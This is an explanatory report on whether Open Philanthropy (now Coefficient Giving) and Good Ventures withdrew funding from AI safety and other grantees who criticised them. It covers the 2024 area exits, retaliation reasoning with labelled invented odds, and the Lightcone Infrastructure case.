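# Grantees who publicly criticized Open Philanthropy and what followed

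## How Open Philanthropy's money reaches grantees, and how to tell whether criticism cost one its funding

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advises wealthy donors on where to give and manages the resulting grants. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Several organizations and researchers have publicly disputed the funder's views on AI, its priorities or its judgment. They had its money, hoped to get it or worked at institutes that relied on it. Some of them later lost a grant or failed to win one, and others kept theirs. People still disagree about whether the criticism affected these outcomes.

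### The adviser and the donors

Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017), and its AI grants go back to 2015. Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that the couple chose not to hire staff at their own foundation because they wanted other donors to be able to use the research and recommendations too.

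Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures are separate organizations, though people often confuse them. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, pays for most of them. In 2023, Good Ventures funded $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and spent only about $4 million in other areas of its own choosing. Good Ventures accepts no unsolicited requests, so Open Philanthropy is nearly the only way to reach its founders' money.

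The two bodies are less separate in their leadership. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair of both of the adviser's boards and Moskovitz as a member of both. For most of its history, the adviser worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It changed its name partly to shed that image and attract other donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025, out of a total of more than $1 billion, so roughly 80% still came from Good Ventures.

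AI is one of about a dozen causes on the list, and its budget has grown fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is over $1 billion, of which August accounted for $352 million. Individual grants have grown too. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, received $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026).

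Nobody publishes an exact figure for the funder's share of the field, but it was roughly 72% in 2025, based on the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of who gives what. The bulletin lists about $400 million from Coefficient Giving, out of some $554 million from all the listed funders. Longview Philanthropy, another donor adviser, was second with $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn mainly funds, gave $35 million. A group that lost Coefficient Giving's funding that year could apply elsewhere, but the other listed funders combined gave well under half as much. These figures count some money twice, where one funder gives through another, and include only the grants that Coefficient Giving made public. The estimates for 2026 are $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to the field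 in 2025. Those amounts would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to a little over half.

### How a grant starts, continues and stops

The adviser's staff find most grantees themselves and only occasionally invite open applications. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual sequence. An investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes up the idea for senior colleagues. If they like it, the investigator spends one to three months on it and takes up about 20 hours of the grantee's time. A longer write-up then goes to the investigator's manager and senior leadership, who decide within a week or two whether to give "conditional approval", typically without hearing from the grantee again. The adviser then sends a formal recommendation to Good Ventures or another paying body, which runs its own legal checks and makes its own decision. After the money is paid, the investigator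 usually checks in with the grantee about every six months.

The paying bodies have funded more than 99.5% of the grants that reached conditional approval, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. Donors' opinions of a grantee may still matter, because the figure leaves out proposals dropped before that stage. Staff who know that Good Ventures will not pay for a certain kind of work, or a certain person, have little reason to spend three months investigating the proposal, so a donor's objection can end it without being counted as a refused recommendation.

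Applicants to an open call start with a shorter application. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, asked for a form that should take no more than an hour. Successful applicants then wrote a full proposal, and those who succeeded at that stage went on to an investigation. Staff could pass a strong proposal to Good Ventures or to any of more than 20 other philanthropists. First grants typically ran for one or two years at $200,000 to $2 million a year, and Coefficient Giving would consider renewal once there was evidence of success.

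Renewing a grant requires a new investigation, with more attention to what the group did with the last grant. Cuts usually happen when the old grant runs out and the next one is smaller, is limited to a single project when the last was unrestricted, or never arrives. The funder rarely takes money back. Sometimes it makes a final payment, called an exit grant, to give the group time to find other money. In an example from outside AI, GiveWell decided in May 2019 to stop supporting Charity Science Health, a global health charity. That December, Open Philanthropy recommended a final $214,425 to cover the charity's running costs through May 2020, a year after the decision, while it looked for other funders, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Charity Science Health — Exit Grant*.

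A group can also lose funding without having changed. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, explained in the 2025 letter that it has historically tried to fund whatever clears a "cost-effectiveness bar", and to set its budgets so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one cause as in another. Last year's grantee can fall below the bar because there are better proposals elsewhere or because Open Philanthropy is short of staff. In October 2024, after the AI governance call had drawn more applications than staff could handle, they raised the bar and warned that they would now reject some proposals they would previously have taken forward. If an applicant criticized Open Philanthropy that September and was refused in November, either the criticism or the higher bar could have explained the refusal.

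Applicants usually have to guess why they were refused. Staff on the AI governance funding call planned to answer everyone but to give no feedback on most initial applications, because they expected so many. When staff do reach a reasoned decision, they record the reasoning in an internal write-up. The public grant pages don't cover refusals, because the communications team drafts a page only after a grant is approved. Groups that staff never approach don't receive a refusal at all. And when a donor's preference prevents a grant, the program officer who tells the applicant may not be free to explain why.

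### Disagreement, criticism and retaliation

"Criticizing Open Philanthropy" can mean several things, and they don't all land on the same desk.

A grantee may publicly disagree with Open Philanthropy about AI without ever mentioning it. The grantee might publish work based on the view that only an international halt to AI development can prevent disaster, or that talk of disaster is overblown. The staff who judge its proposals will notice the disagreement. In their call for AI governance proposals, they told applicants that familiarity with Open Philanthropy's outlook would probably help, but also that they expected many strong applicants to hold views that "differ significantly" from those of most of its AI staff.

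A grantee might go further and criticize Open Philanthropy's strategy, arguing in public that its grants have sped up the race to build powerful AI, that it neglects some approach, or that no single funder should have so much influence over a field. This criticism is aimed at the program staff and leaders who will handle the grantee's next renewal.

A grantee might also criticize Moskovitz or Tuna personally, for their motives, politics or conduct. A program officer might disregard this and still rate the grantee's work highly, but the couple can refuse to pay for the grant.

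Retaliation is a cut or refusal made because the grantee criticized the funder. A disagreement effect is a cut or refusal made because the funder does not share the grantee's views or think well of its work, whether or not the grantee ever criticized anyone. The test is whether the same group, with the same opinions and output, would have received the money if it had stayed silent about its funder. If it would have, the cut or refusal was retaliation. Otherwise, the cause was the disagreement or something unrelated to either the criticism or the disagreement.

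The selection criteria can produce the disagreement effect without any ill will. Applicants to the AI governance call had to show a plausible "theory of change", meaning an account of how the work would reduce the risk, and good "strategic judgment". A group that thinks the funder's strategy is wrong usually favors a rival one, which the funder probably considers mistaken. Even a fair-minded reviewer will therefore tend to score the group badly on both criteria.

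Suppose a grantee publishes an attack that Open Philanthropy's staff consider badly argued, and they cut its funding because they now think less of its judgment. If the same argument in a private memo would have led to the same cut, the staff were reacting to the quality of the reasoning, and the case belongs with the disagreement effect. If they cut the funding only because the attack was public, it was retaliation. Outsiders will seldom know enough to tell which it was.

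Critics of the funder have reason to worry about both retaliation and the disagreement effect. Even if no one retaliates, the disagreement effect can narrow the range of opinion in a field that depends heavily on one source of money. A chilling effect is different from both. It occurs when people hold back criticism because they expect to lose money or standing for it, even if they are mistaken.

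### Five questions for every case

1. Which came first, the criticism or the cut? A cut cannot punish criticism that nobody had yet made, and a group that has already lost its grant has less to lose by complaining. The date that counts is the date of the decision. Charity Science Health received its last grant seven months after GiveWell had decided to stop, so payment dates alone would mislead.
2. What reason did the funder give? Funders can be wrong about their own motives or hide them. Still, a reason that the funder stated before the criticism, or applied to other groups as well, deserves more trust than one that first appeared after a complaint.
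3. What happened to similar groups that did not criticize? Without some idea of how often quiet groups lose their money, nobody can say whether a critic's loss is unusual.
4. What happened to other critics? If many of them kept their grants, a general policy of retaliation is unlikely. One donor's grudge against one person would remain possible.
5. Which rival explanations fit? The funder may have left the whole area, run short of staff, found the results weak or decided that other donors had the need covered. Sometimes the group never asked for a renewal.

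The third question does most of the work, and some arithmetic shows why. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a funder abandons an area, and 90% of the groups in it lose their money whether or not they complain. One of the losers had criticized the funder. Suppose also that a vindictive funder would have made the critic's loss nearly certain, at 99%. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of two likelihoods:

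chance of the loss if the funder retaliates ÷ chance of the loss if it does not = 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1

Multiplying the odds of retaliation before the news by the ratio gives the odds after it. An observer who began with a 20% suspicion had odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.1 gives 0.275, a probability of just under 22%, so the loss barely changes the observer's estimate. Even a more vindictive funder would not make the loss much stronger evidence, because no chance exceeds 100% and the ratio in this area therefore can't rise above 1 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.11.

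Other invented cases come out very differently.

| Invented case | Chance if the funder retaliates | Chance if it does not | Ratio | A 20% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic loses its grant in an abandoned area | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Critic keeps its grant in an abandoned area | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 2% |
| Critic loses its grant in an area the funder still supports | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
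| The same loss, but quiet groups with the critic's views lose theirs half the time | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 29% |

In the abandoned area, a critic who keeps their grant is far more informative than one who loses it. Ten critics who all lost their grants there, each through a separate decision, would give a combined ratio of only about 2.6, while two losses in an area the funder still supports would give 64. This matters in practice because Good Ventures withdrew from some areas in 2024, which affected critics and non-critics alike.

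The last row shows the disagreement effect. The critic should be compared with groups that share its views but kept quiet about the funder. Comparing it with all groups in the area instead gives a ratio of 8, which looks like strong evidence of retaliation. If the quiet groups that share its views lose their funding half the time, most of that apparent evidence disappears. Real data on these groups are also the hardest to find, because a group that has unpopular views, gets no grant and says nothing about it leaves little record.

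### Gaps in the public record

Base rates for judging real cases are hard to find because the sources that might supply them are very incomplete, and nobody publishes a list of refusals. The decisive exchanges happen in emails, calls and internal write-ups. Outsiders see these only when one of the parties chooses to publish, and that party will naturally pick what supports its own account.

Grants that went through are easier to trace, though never completely. Before the renaming, Open Philanthropy published almost all of its grants. It withheld some to protect the grantee's safety or privacy, or because the details might help the grantee's political opponents, according to *Our process for publishing grant pages*. A backlog could also delay a grant's page. In 2023 the staff stopped naming most individual recipients on new pages and removed some names from old ones, which makes it harder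 to trace what happened to a researcher who held a grant personally.

The full public database ended with the renaming. Each of Coefficient Giving's funds now has its own page of "featured grants", as the organization announced in November 2025. According to the same announcement, staff in the early years published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, a habit that "didn't scale well". The *AI safety funder bulletin* counted 226 AI safety grants for 2025 on the new pages. But Berger's letter counts more than 200 from the technical safety team alone, which would leave few for governance and fieldbuilding, so the pages probably omit some grants or combine several into one entry.

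Volunteers have tried to fill the gap. The *EA Grants Database* gathers grants published by funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and has been close to this funder from the start. An early user noticed that the database showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although one of the funder's own pages listed newer ones, and the site's creator fixed the fault. Manifund's *Trace* similarly compiles AI safety grants from public sources. Neither can include a grant that the funder has not disclosed. If a critic has no entry, the funder may have refused a grant or not published it, an update may be late, or the critic may never have applied.

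## Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from some areas, which hit critics and non-critics alike

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some smaller areas. The groups that lost money included both public critics of the funder and groups that had not publicly criticized it. The non-critics' losses provide a base rate for judging whether criticism contributed to the critics' losses.

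### The announcement

On June 14, Good Ventures announced on its blog that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, enter no new causes in the near term. It said the cuts were less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and it was not closing any whole program. Five percent of the $575 million it had paid out on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023 would be about $29 million. The cuts were small for the foundation, but some recipients depended heavily on its funding. Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that works to develop the scientific study of wild animals' welfare, got about half its budget from grants Open Philanthropy recommended.

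Good Ventures briefly explained that it had expanded into so many strategies that its leaders were stretched too thin, and that they wanted fewer, on which they felt "more bought in". It apologized to the grantees and told them the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It acknowledged that it was probably passing up significant chances to do good, which it hoped other donors would take. It had told the most directly affected grantees before the announcement, so criticism that someone first made in the debate afterward can't explain why their group lost funding.

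The donors, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision to withdraw. Alexander Berger apologized on the Effective Altruism Forum for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to anticipate it. He warned that staff would now set a higher bar for grants that drew on Good Ventures' limited attention. When commenters asked whether Open Philanthropy could still fund what it thought best, Berger agreed that the lost share of its most valuable grants would be "non-trivial" but said that whether it was "huge" was a matter of judgment.

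An anonymous commenter suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders wanted to leave the areas too. The commenter cited conversations with people who had dealt with the leadership, but offered no evidence that outsiders could check. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was still open to work in these areas if another donor wanted to pay for it.

### The dropped areas

*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* pointed out a few months later that neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list of what it had dropped. Grantees and forum users pieced one together. One commenter named wild animals, all invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), gene editing and digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally.

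Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* gives the fullest outside list of AI-related areas that Good Ventures withdrew from. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had just helped choose grants for the SFF. The list uses Todd's own categories: many Republican-leaning think tanks, "post-alignment" causes such as digital sentience and the regulation of explosive economic growth, the rationality community, and outreach to high school students.

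| Area | Who reported the exit | What the funder confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Wild Animal Initiative, forum commenters | An "exit grant" to a university program |
| Farmed insects and shrimp | Forum commenters | Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example of work he lacked conviction about |
| Digital minds | Forum commenters, Todd | Berger named it as a new area Good Ventures would not enter |
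| Rationality community | Oliver Habryka, Todd | An "exit grant" to one summer program, and comments by Moskovitz |
| Right-of-center AI policy | Habryka, Todd | A restriction on "some kinds" of advocacy |
| Macrostrategy (research on humanity's long-run prospects) | Habryka, Todd in part | Nothing in 2024, but Good Ventures reopened to some of it in 2025 |
| High school outreach | Todd | Nothing beyond the same summer program |
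| Gene editing | One commenter | Nothing |

Todd distinguished these categories from groups that Open Philanthropy had rated below its bar, such as most of those working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an idealized reasoner would behave. A group in an excluded category could have lost its grant because of the exclusion, a low rating, or both.

Other funding was hard to find. Todd guessed that groups in the excluded categories, and some others that Good Ventures did not fully fund, could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that they had to meet a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF's latest round. The SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round, but it gave more than $19 million and still left funding gaps.

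### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered critics at length in the comments under Berger's post, and asked readers to quote those comments instead of paraphrasing them. He wrote that the exits fell "somewhere in the intersection of low conviction + highest pain potential". Moskovitz did not write the forum post titled "Ending Open Philanthropy Project", which is satire.

He explained that every cause took some of his energy, and that causes he doubted took more. He had thought for a long time about whether money for insects would do more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs, and nobody had yet persuaded him that it would. The sums were small but growing, and so was the number of similar areas. He preferred that someone who felt strongly about insects take over.

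The "pain" he described included responsibility for whatever the money ended up supporting. He no longer wanted to find that he had paid for a platform given to "somebody I personally loathe". He also counted political influence, which he listed with energy, attention and stress as "more finite than capital". He was anxious about retribution for the couple's national political work too, though he believed in the work and was willing to accept the consequences.

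Commenters suggested that Moskovitz could distance himself from unusual grants by endowing an independent body to make them. He had once proposed the same thing, and his team had told him it was naive. He gave an example from San Francisco, where many people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he had not voted for. In 2019 the foundation had funded a group's unrelated work, and the group supported Boudin in later years. A public clarification helped only a little.

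Many readers condensed all this to "PR risk". Moskovitz objected, though he was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about work that could hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in ways that caused other problems. Moskovitz called this "basically right", then withdrew the remark when readers took it to be about reputation alone. He had meant to endorse the wider version and called PR risk "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". His other comments support this account on insects, where he described doubt and divided attention. His explanation on digital minds was closer to PR risk. He feared the topic would make people think that AI safety was about machines waking up as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other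 ways.

He also described losing confidence in Open Philanthropy's advice. When Habryka suggested letting the organization decide whether a group's work reduced AI risk, Moskovitz replied, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." Before 2024, outsiders could reasonably assume that a group without a grant had failed to convince Open Philanthropy's staff. That assumption became less reliable, because the staff might now admire a group and still be unable to get Good Ventures to fund it.

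Criticism was one of the burdens he described. When a commenter asked for more detail on particular decisions, he declined because "additional information is used as additional attack surface area", and said he meant attacks from effective altruists. He had concluded that it was better to explain less. This is direct evidence that criticism affected how openly he spoke, but much weaker evidence that it affected grants, because he never gave a grantee's criticism as a reason for ending one.

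### Areas or associations

Habryka doubted that Good Ventures had chosen what to cut by area. Lightcone had lost Good Ventures' support even though it works on AI safety, a cause the foundation was still expanding, so the subject of its work could not explain its exclusion. Habryka thought, based on an email about the cuts and what others had said, that Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions that people might arrive at".

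Moskovitz read this as an accusation of lying, which Habryka denied making. Moskovitz then accepted much of the description. He had begun with a "scalpel", judging grants one at a time, but his impressions when approving them turned out to be a poor guide to their results. He couldn't know everyone in the community, so "broad strokes were pragmatically needed", and he wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore". Habryka found this a reasonable summary but still said Berger's post should have been clearer about it.

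Good Ventures seems to have dropped animal work because of its subject, not the groups' associations, since a program run by two New York University professors lost its support along with independent charities. A choice by subject should have ended funding for every group working on a dropped subject. If Good Ventures had chosen by association, associated groups should have lost funding together even if their work was quite different, while others doing similar work kept theirs.

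The exits from rationality groups look more like a choice based on association. Todd's entry covers LessWrong; Lightcone; SPARC, a summer program for teenagers; the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety group. They mostly share the community they came from. Moskovitz's complaint was also about that community's norms, especially "decoupling", the habit of judging what people say on one subject apart from their views on others. He thought it had made room for people with fringe views. Habryka replied that the community was very selective about whom it respected, and that a donor could support its work on AI without joining it.

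Habryka's charge therefore fits some of the exits. But excluding people by association differs from retaliation, because it harms silent members of the community as much as outspoken ones. It also gives people a reason to be careful about whom they are seen with.

### Right-of-center AI policy

Habryka also claimed, piecing together what others had said, that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. If so, policy groups would have a financial reason to avoid Republicans, and AI policy could become a partisan issue.

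Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handles AI governance and policy, posts under the forum username lukeprog. On November 14, 2024, he wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that work with conservative audiences was "especially urgent and neglected" and that his team regularly recommended it to several funders. A reader noticed that the sentence about funders didn't mention Good Ventures and asked whether to infer anything from that. Five days later, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said the limits were fuzzy and might change, but were "pretty far" from what Habryka had claimed. Another reader asked which kinds he meant, and Muehlhauser did not reply.

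So there was a restriction, but it was narrower than Habryka had described. It is unclear whether it was part of the June exits, because Muehlhauser did not say when Good Ventures had first raised it. It also did not cover all contact with the right. Muehlhauser pointed out that Good Ventures funded plenty of work involving Republicans, including fellowships run by Horizon, which places technology specialists in government and policy jobs. Another commenter recalled that, outside AI, Open Philanthropy had in 2021 supported a criminal justice center at the American Conservative Union, which runs the conservative conference CPAC.

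One participant tried to settle the matter by having a language model sort 151 grants from 2024. It classified none as going to a right-of-center American think tank and 11 as left-of-center policy work. The sorting was crude, since the 11 included grants to a trade association for plant-based foods and to housing campaigners whose politics are hard to place. The lack of grants to right-of-center think tanks in one year is also hard to interpret without data on how many applied and how good their proposals were. Muehlhauser said that years of searching had turned up only a few that cleared the team's bar. Other donors had millions of dollars available for this work, perhaps tens of millions, but too few good proposals to fund. Habryka thought the team wasn't meeting most of the people who could do the work well.

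Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much of Good Ventures' funding other donors could replace. Muehlhauser wrote that in the past year Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had just stopped funding. Staff who wanted to punish those groups probably would not have helped them find new money. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, leaving out money that donors would have given anyway. Muehlhauser rejected that figure but did not give another. Good Ventures provided roughly 80% of the total in 2025, but that percentage is not comparable with Habryka's because it includes the money he left out.

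### Groups that lost money without being known as critics

None of the following groups was known for attacking the funder. The evidence that they lost funding ranges from a statement by the funder to almost nothing.

New York University's Wild Animal Welfare program is one of the clearest cases. Its support began in August 2022, and in July 2024 it received $200,000 that Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* calls an "exit grant".

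Wild Animal Initiative told its supporters that Good Ventures was requiring Open Philanthropy to phase out funding for wild animal welfare. In its 2025 plans, the group cut the amount it would pass on to other researchers from $2,000,000 to $670,000 because of the exit, and expected few or no new hires. The Navigation Fund, a newer foundation backed by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, then offered to cover the gap through 2026.

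Rethink Priorities, a research organization, was apparently in good standing. In January 2024, five months before the announcement, it received $2,100,000 for research on animals, global health, AI policy and other subjects, according to Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities* grant record. A forum account of its finances from later that year reported that the exits had ended funding for much of its recent research on shrimp, farmed insects and wild animals. The Navigation Fund had promised to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. The account also reported a significant loss of funding for digital minds, but called that part speculative. Berger described digital minds as an area Good Ventures had not yet entered, so some of the reported loss may have been money that Rethink Priorities had hoped for but never had.

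SPARC matters most for the AI cases because it belongs to the rationality community. It is a two-week summer program that teaches quantitative and applied reasoning to talented high school students. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $700,000 for it over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*. When that money ran out in August 2024, SPARC received a final $180,000, which Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* labels an "exit grant". At the earlier rate of $350,000 a year, this covered about six months. The funding may have ended because of SPARC's community or because its students were teenagers, since Todd listed high school outreach as a separate dropped category.

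The record doesn't establish whether ESPR, a similar rationality camp in Europe, also lost its funding. Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC rationality camp programs* reports that FABRIC, which runs ESPR, was awarded $500,000 over two years for camps on rationality. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to FABRIC* dates that award to January 2024 and lists another $582,000 for general support that November, five months after the exits. The second grant's title follows Open Philanthropy's usual form, which suggests but doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy recommended it. It could be a renewal, or it could be an exit grant, since SPARC's final payment was also titled "General Support".

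For animal groups the comparison is straightforward. Good Ventures left wild animal welfare as a whole, so a critic who lost a grant there would have lost it anyway. For rationality groups it rests on one confirmed case. A standard rule of thumb for very small samples, the rule of succession, gives a rough idea of how much one case can tell:

estimated chance of a loss = (losses seen + 1) ÷ (groups seen + 2)

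With SPARC alone, the rule puts a rationality group's chance of losing funding without retaliation at 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%. Even if a vindictive funder were certain to cut off a critic, the loss would be only 1 ÷ 0.67, or 1.5, times as likely with retaliation as without it. An observer with a 20% suspicion of retaliation should raise it to 27% at most. If ESPR turned out to have kept its funding, the estimate would fall to 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, and the same suspicion could rise to 33%. Either way, a rationality group's loss of funding in 2024 is weak evidence that the funder punished it for speaking out. But the rule assumes no other knowledge of how often such groups lost money, and one more well-documented case could change these estimates noticeably.

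Comparing critics with non-critics would also show no difference if a donor tired of a community because several of its members kept attacking him and stopped funding all of it, since the quiet members would lose their money along with the critics. Moskovitz's complaints about attacks from effective altruists make this possibility hard to dismiss. But he also stopped funding work on insects and wild animals, where no comparable group of critics is known, and his stated objections to the rationality community were to its norms and the people it accepted.

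### The partial reversal of October 2025

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced in a comment under Berger's original post that Good Ventures had relaxed some of its limits. Good Ventures was open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals in right-of-center AI policy and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy. Open Philanthropy did not consider this "a huge update", because it was already directing more such work to other donors.

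The comment did not mention the rationality community or animals. Later that year, Wild Animal Initiative (2025) still described Open Philanthropy as leaving the field of wild animal welfare. In its *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, it also expected its replacement funding from The Navigation Fund to end, with no further grants for wild animals until at least 2027.

It is hard to tell what Good Ventures has funded in the reopened areas, because the full public grants database ended a month later.

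## Lightcone Infrastructure and Oliver Habryka

In October 2023, Open Philanthropy cut part of its funding for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit Oliver Habryka runs in Berkeley, California. Lightcone was also one of the rationality groups that lost Good Ventures' support in the 2024 exits. Habryka has since publicly told Moskovitz that the grants made with his money do more harm than good. Both funding decisions came before Habryka's harshest statements, but he and the funder had already disagreed for years.

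Lightcone runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical AI safety. It also owns Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet that it rents out for conferences and residencies. It builds websites for other groups. Its site for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how powerful AI might arrive, drew more than 9 million views in 2025. Lightcone has also built software with the SFF that combines the judgments of many independent grant evaluators, and it ran its own funding round, Lightspeed Grants.

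| Date | Funding | Public criticism |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Open Philanthropy recommends $4.5 million over two years | – |
| About April 2023 | Lightcone asks for more, including money for Lightspeed Grants | – |
| October 2023 | Lightcone gets $2.96 million over two years, of which $370,000 is an exit grant | – |
| June 2024 | Good Ventures announces its exits, which cover Lightcone | Days later, Habryka calls the funder's whole portfolio "quite bad for the world" |
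| Second half of 2024 | Lightcone asks the public for donations | Habryka lists groups that he thinks can no longer get the funder's money |
| April 2025 | – | Habryka gives a podcast interview about the funder |
| October 2025 | Good Ventures reopens some areas but doesn't mention rationality groups | – |
| December 2025 | Lightcone holds another fundraiser | Habryka writes that a "blacklist" still seems to apply |

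### The partial cut of 2023

The 2022 money was for general support. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* lists the LessWrong forum and the Lightcone offices, a shared office space, as examples of the work it would fund. The next award was smaller and had more conditions. According to Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023), $2.59 million of it was for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", and the $370,000 exit grant covered everything else Lightcone did.

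Averaged over two years each, the awards were $2.25 million and $1.48 million a year, a drop of about a third. The actual drop may have been different, because the second award came only a year into the first award's two-year period and the payments may have overlapped.

Habryka described the 2023 decision in June 2024, in the comments under Open Philanthropy's post about the exits. He had applied about 14 months earlier, so around April 2023, and had wanted money for Lightspeed Grants. He got the strong impression that his grantmakers considered his work on Lightspeed and the SFF a waste of time. After six months of delays, they told him "out of the blue" that they would fund only LessWrong. They had never asked how much he wanted or what it would cost, so he guessed that they had never really considered it.

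The dates in his account match the record, since six months after April is October, when the award became official. His description of the cut is slightly too broad, because the award also paid for exploring new projects.

Open Philanthropy did not publish a reason for the exit grant. One commenter thought the decision sounded sensible because Jaan Tallinn already wanted to give large sums and Lightcone was helping him do it, so it was natural for him to pay. The commenter added that if Open Philanthropy had paid, the result would have looked less like an independent source of money and more like a branch of Open Philanthropy. Habryka replied that Lightspeed was meant to bring in donors beyond Tallinn, and that he had asked only for development and running costs, not for money to give away. But he agreed that leaving the work to Tallinn was "not a crazy decision". He thought years of discouragement,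 mostly in casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them, had done more damage.

Moskovitz wrote that, like Habryka, he wanted more funders. He said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged Habryka from the work, and he accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time.

Lightcone had also changed since 2022. After a year or two of running the office space, it bought a hotel for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million on renovations and opened it as Lighthaven. Open Philanthropy staff who had recommended money for an office and a forum now had to judge a forum, a large property and a grantmaking project. They could have liked the forum and doubted the rest regardless of what Habryka said about them. Lightcone's December 2025 fundraising post supports this. In it, Lightcone reported that its funders other than the SFF had always been less enthusiastic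 about its work on funding than about its other projects.

It is harder to tell when Habryka began criticizing the funder. In the June 2024 comments he said he had argued "many times over the years" for Open Philanthropy to pay for an endowment that would make grants independently. He also mentioned important disagreements with how its former leader, Holden Karnofsky, had run the organization. Another commenter already thought of him as the one person openly frustrated with Moskovitz. The staff who handled his 2023 application probably knew about some of this. But those remarks don't show whether he had voiced his criticisms in public before October 2023 or only to the people concerned.

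If he had, and the staff resented it, they reacted mildly. They kept paying for LessWrong, the project most closely identified with him and his community. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose staff who wanted to punish a critic would still have renewed the main grant 30% of the time, and staff with no such wish would have renewed it 80% of the time. The renewal is then 0.375 times as likely (0.30 ÷ 0.80) if they were retaliating, which lowers a 20% suspicion of retaliation to about 9%. The exit grant is some evidence of retaliation, but a disagreement about Lightcone's side projects explains it at least as well.

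### The end of Good Ventures' support

The donors made the 2024 decision, whereas staff had made the one in 2023. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote in a comment on Lightcone's late-2024 fundraiser that Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone or how much to give, because Good Ventures had left "this broad space". Rose was not sure what Open Philanthropy would have decided.

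Rose thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for bringing capable people into AI safety. He said readers who shared Lightcone's approach could reasonably consider it one of their best options for a donation. Habryka has gone further, writing that every institution that used to fund Lightcone still considers it highly cost-effective. Rose's comment doesn't quite support that. He had no strong view of Lightcone's other projects, and he suspected that extra money for LessWrong had diminishing returns because users write most of its content. He guessed that its returns fell off three to ten times more steeply than those of many other grantees, but called this estimate "very made-up".

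Rose's team had also surveyed people who it thought were doing some of the most promising work on catastrophic risks, and asked what had helped them get there. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. For the earlier survey, the team weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be, and then estimated what each program had spent per point of impact:

| Program | Approximate cost per point, 2020 survey |
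|---|---|
| SPARC | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

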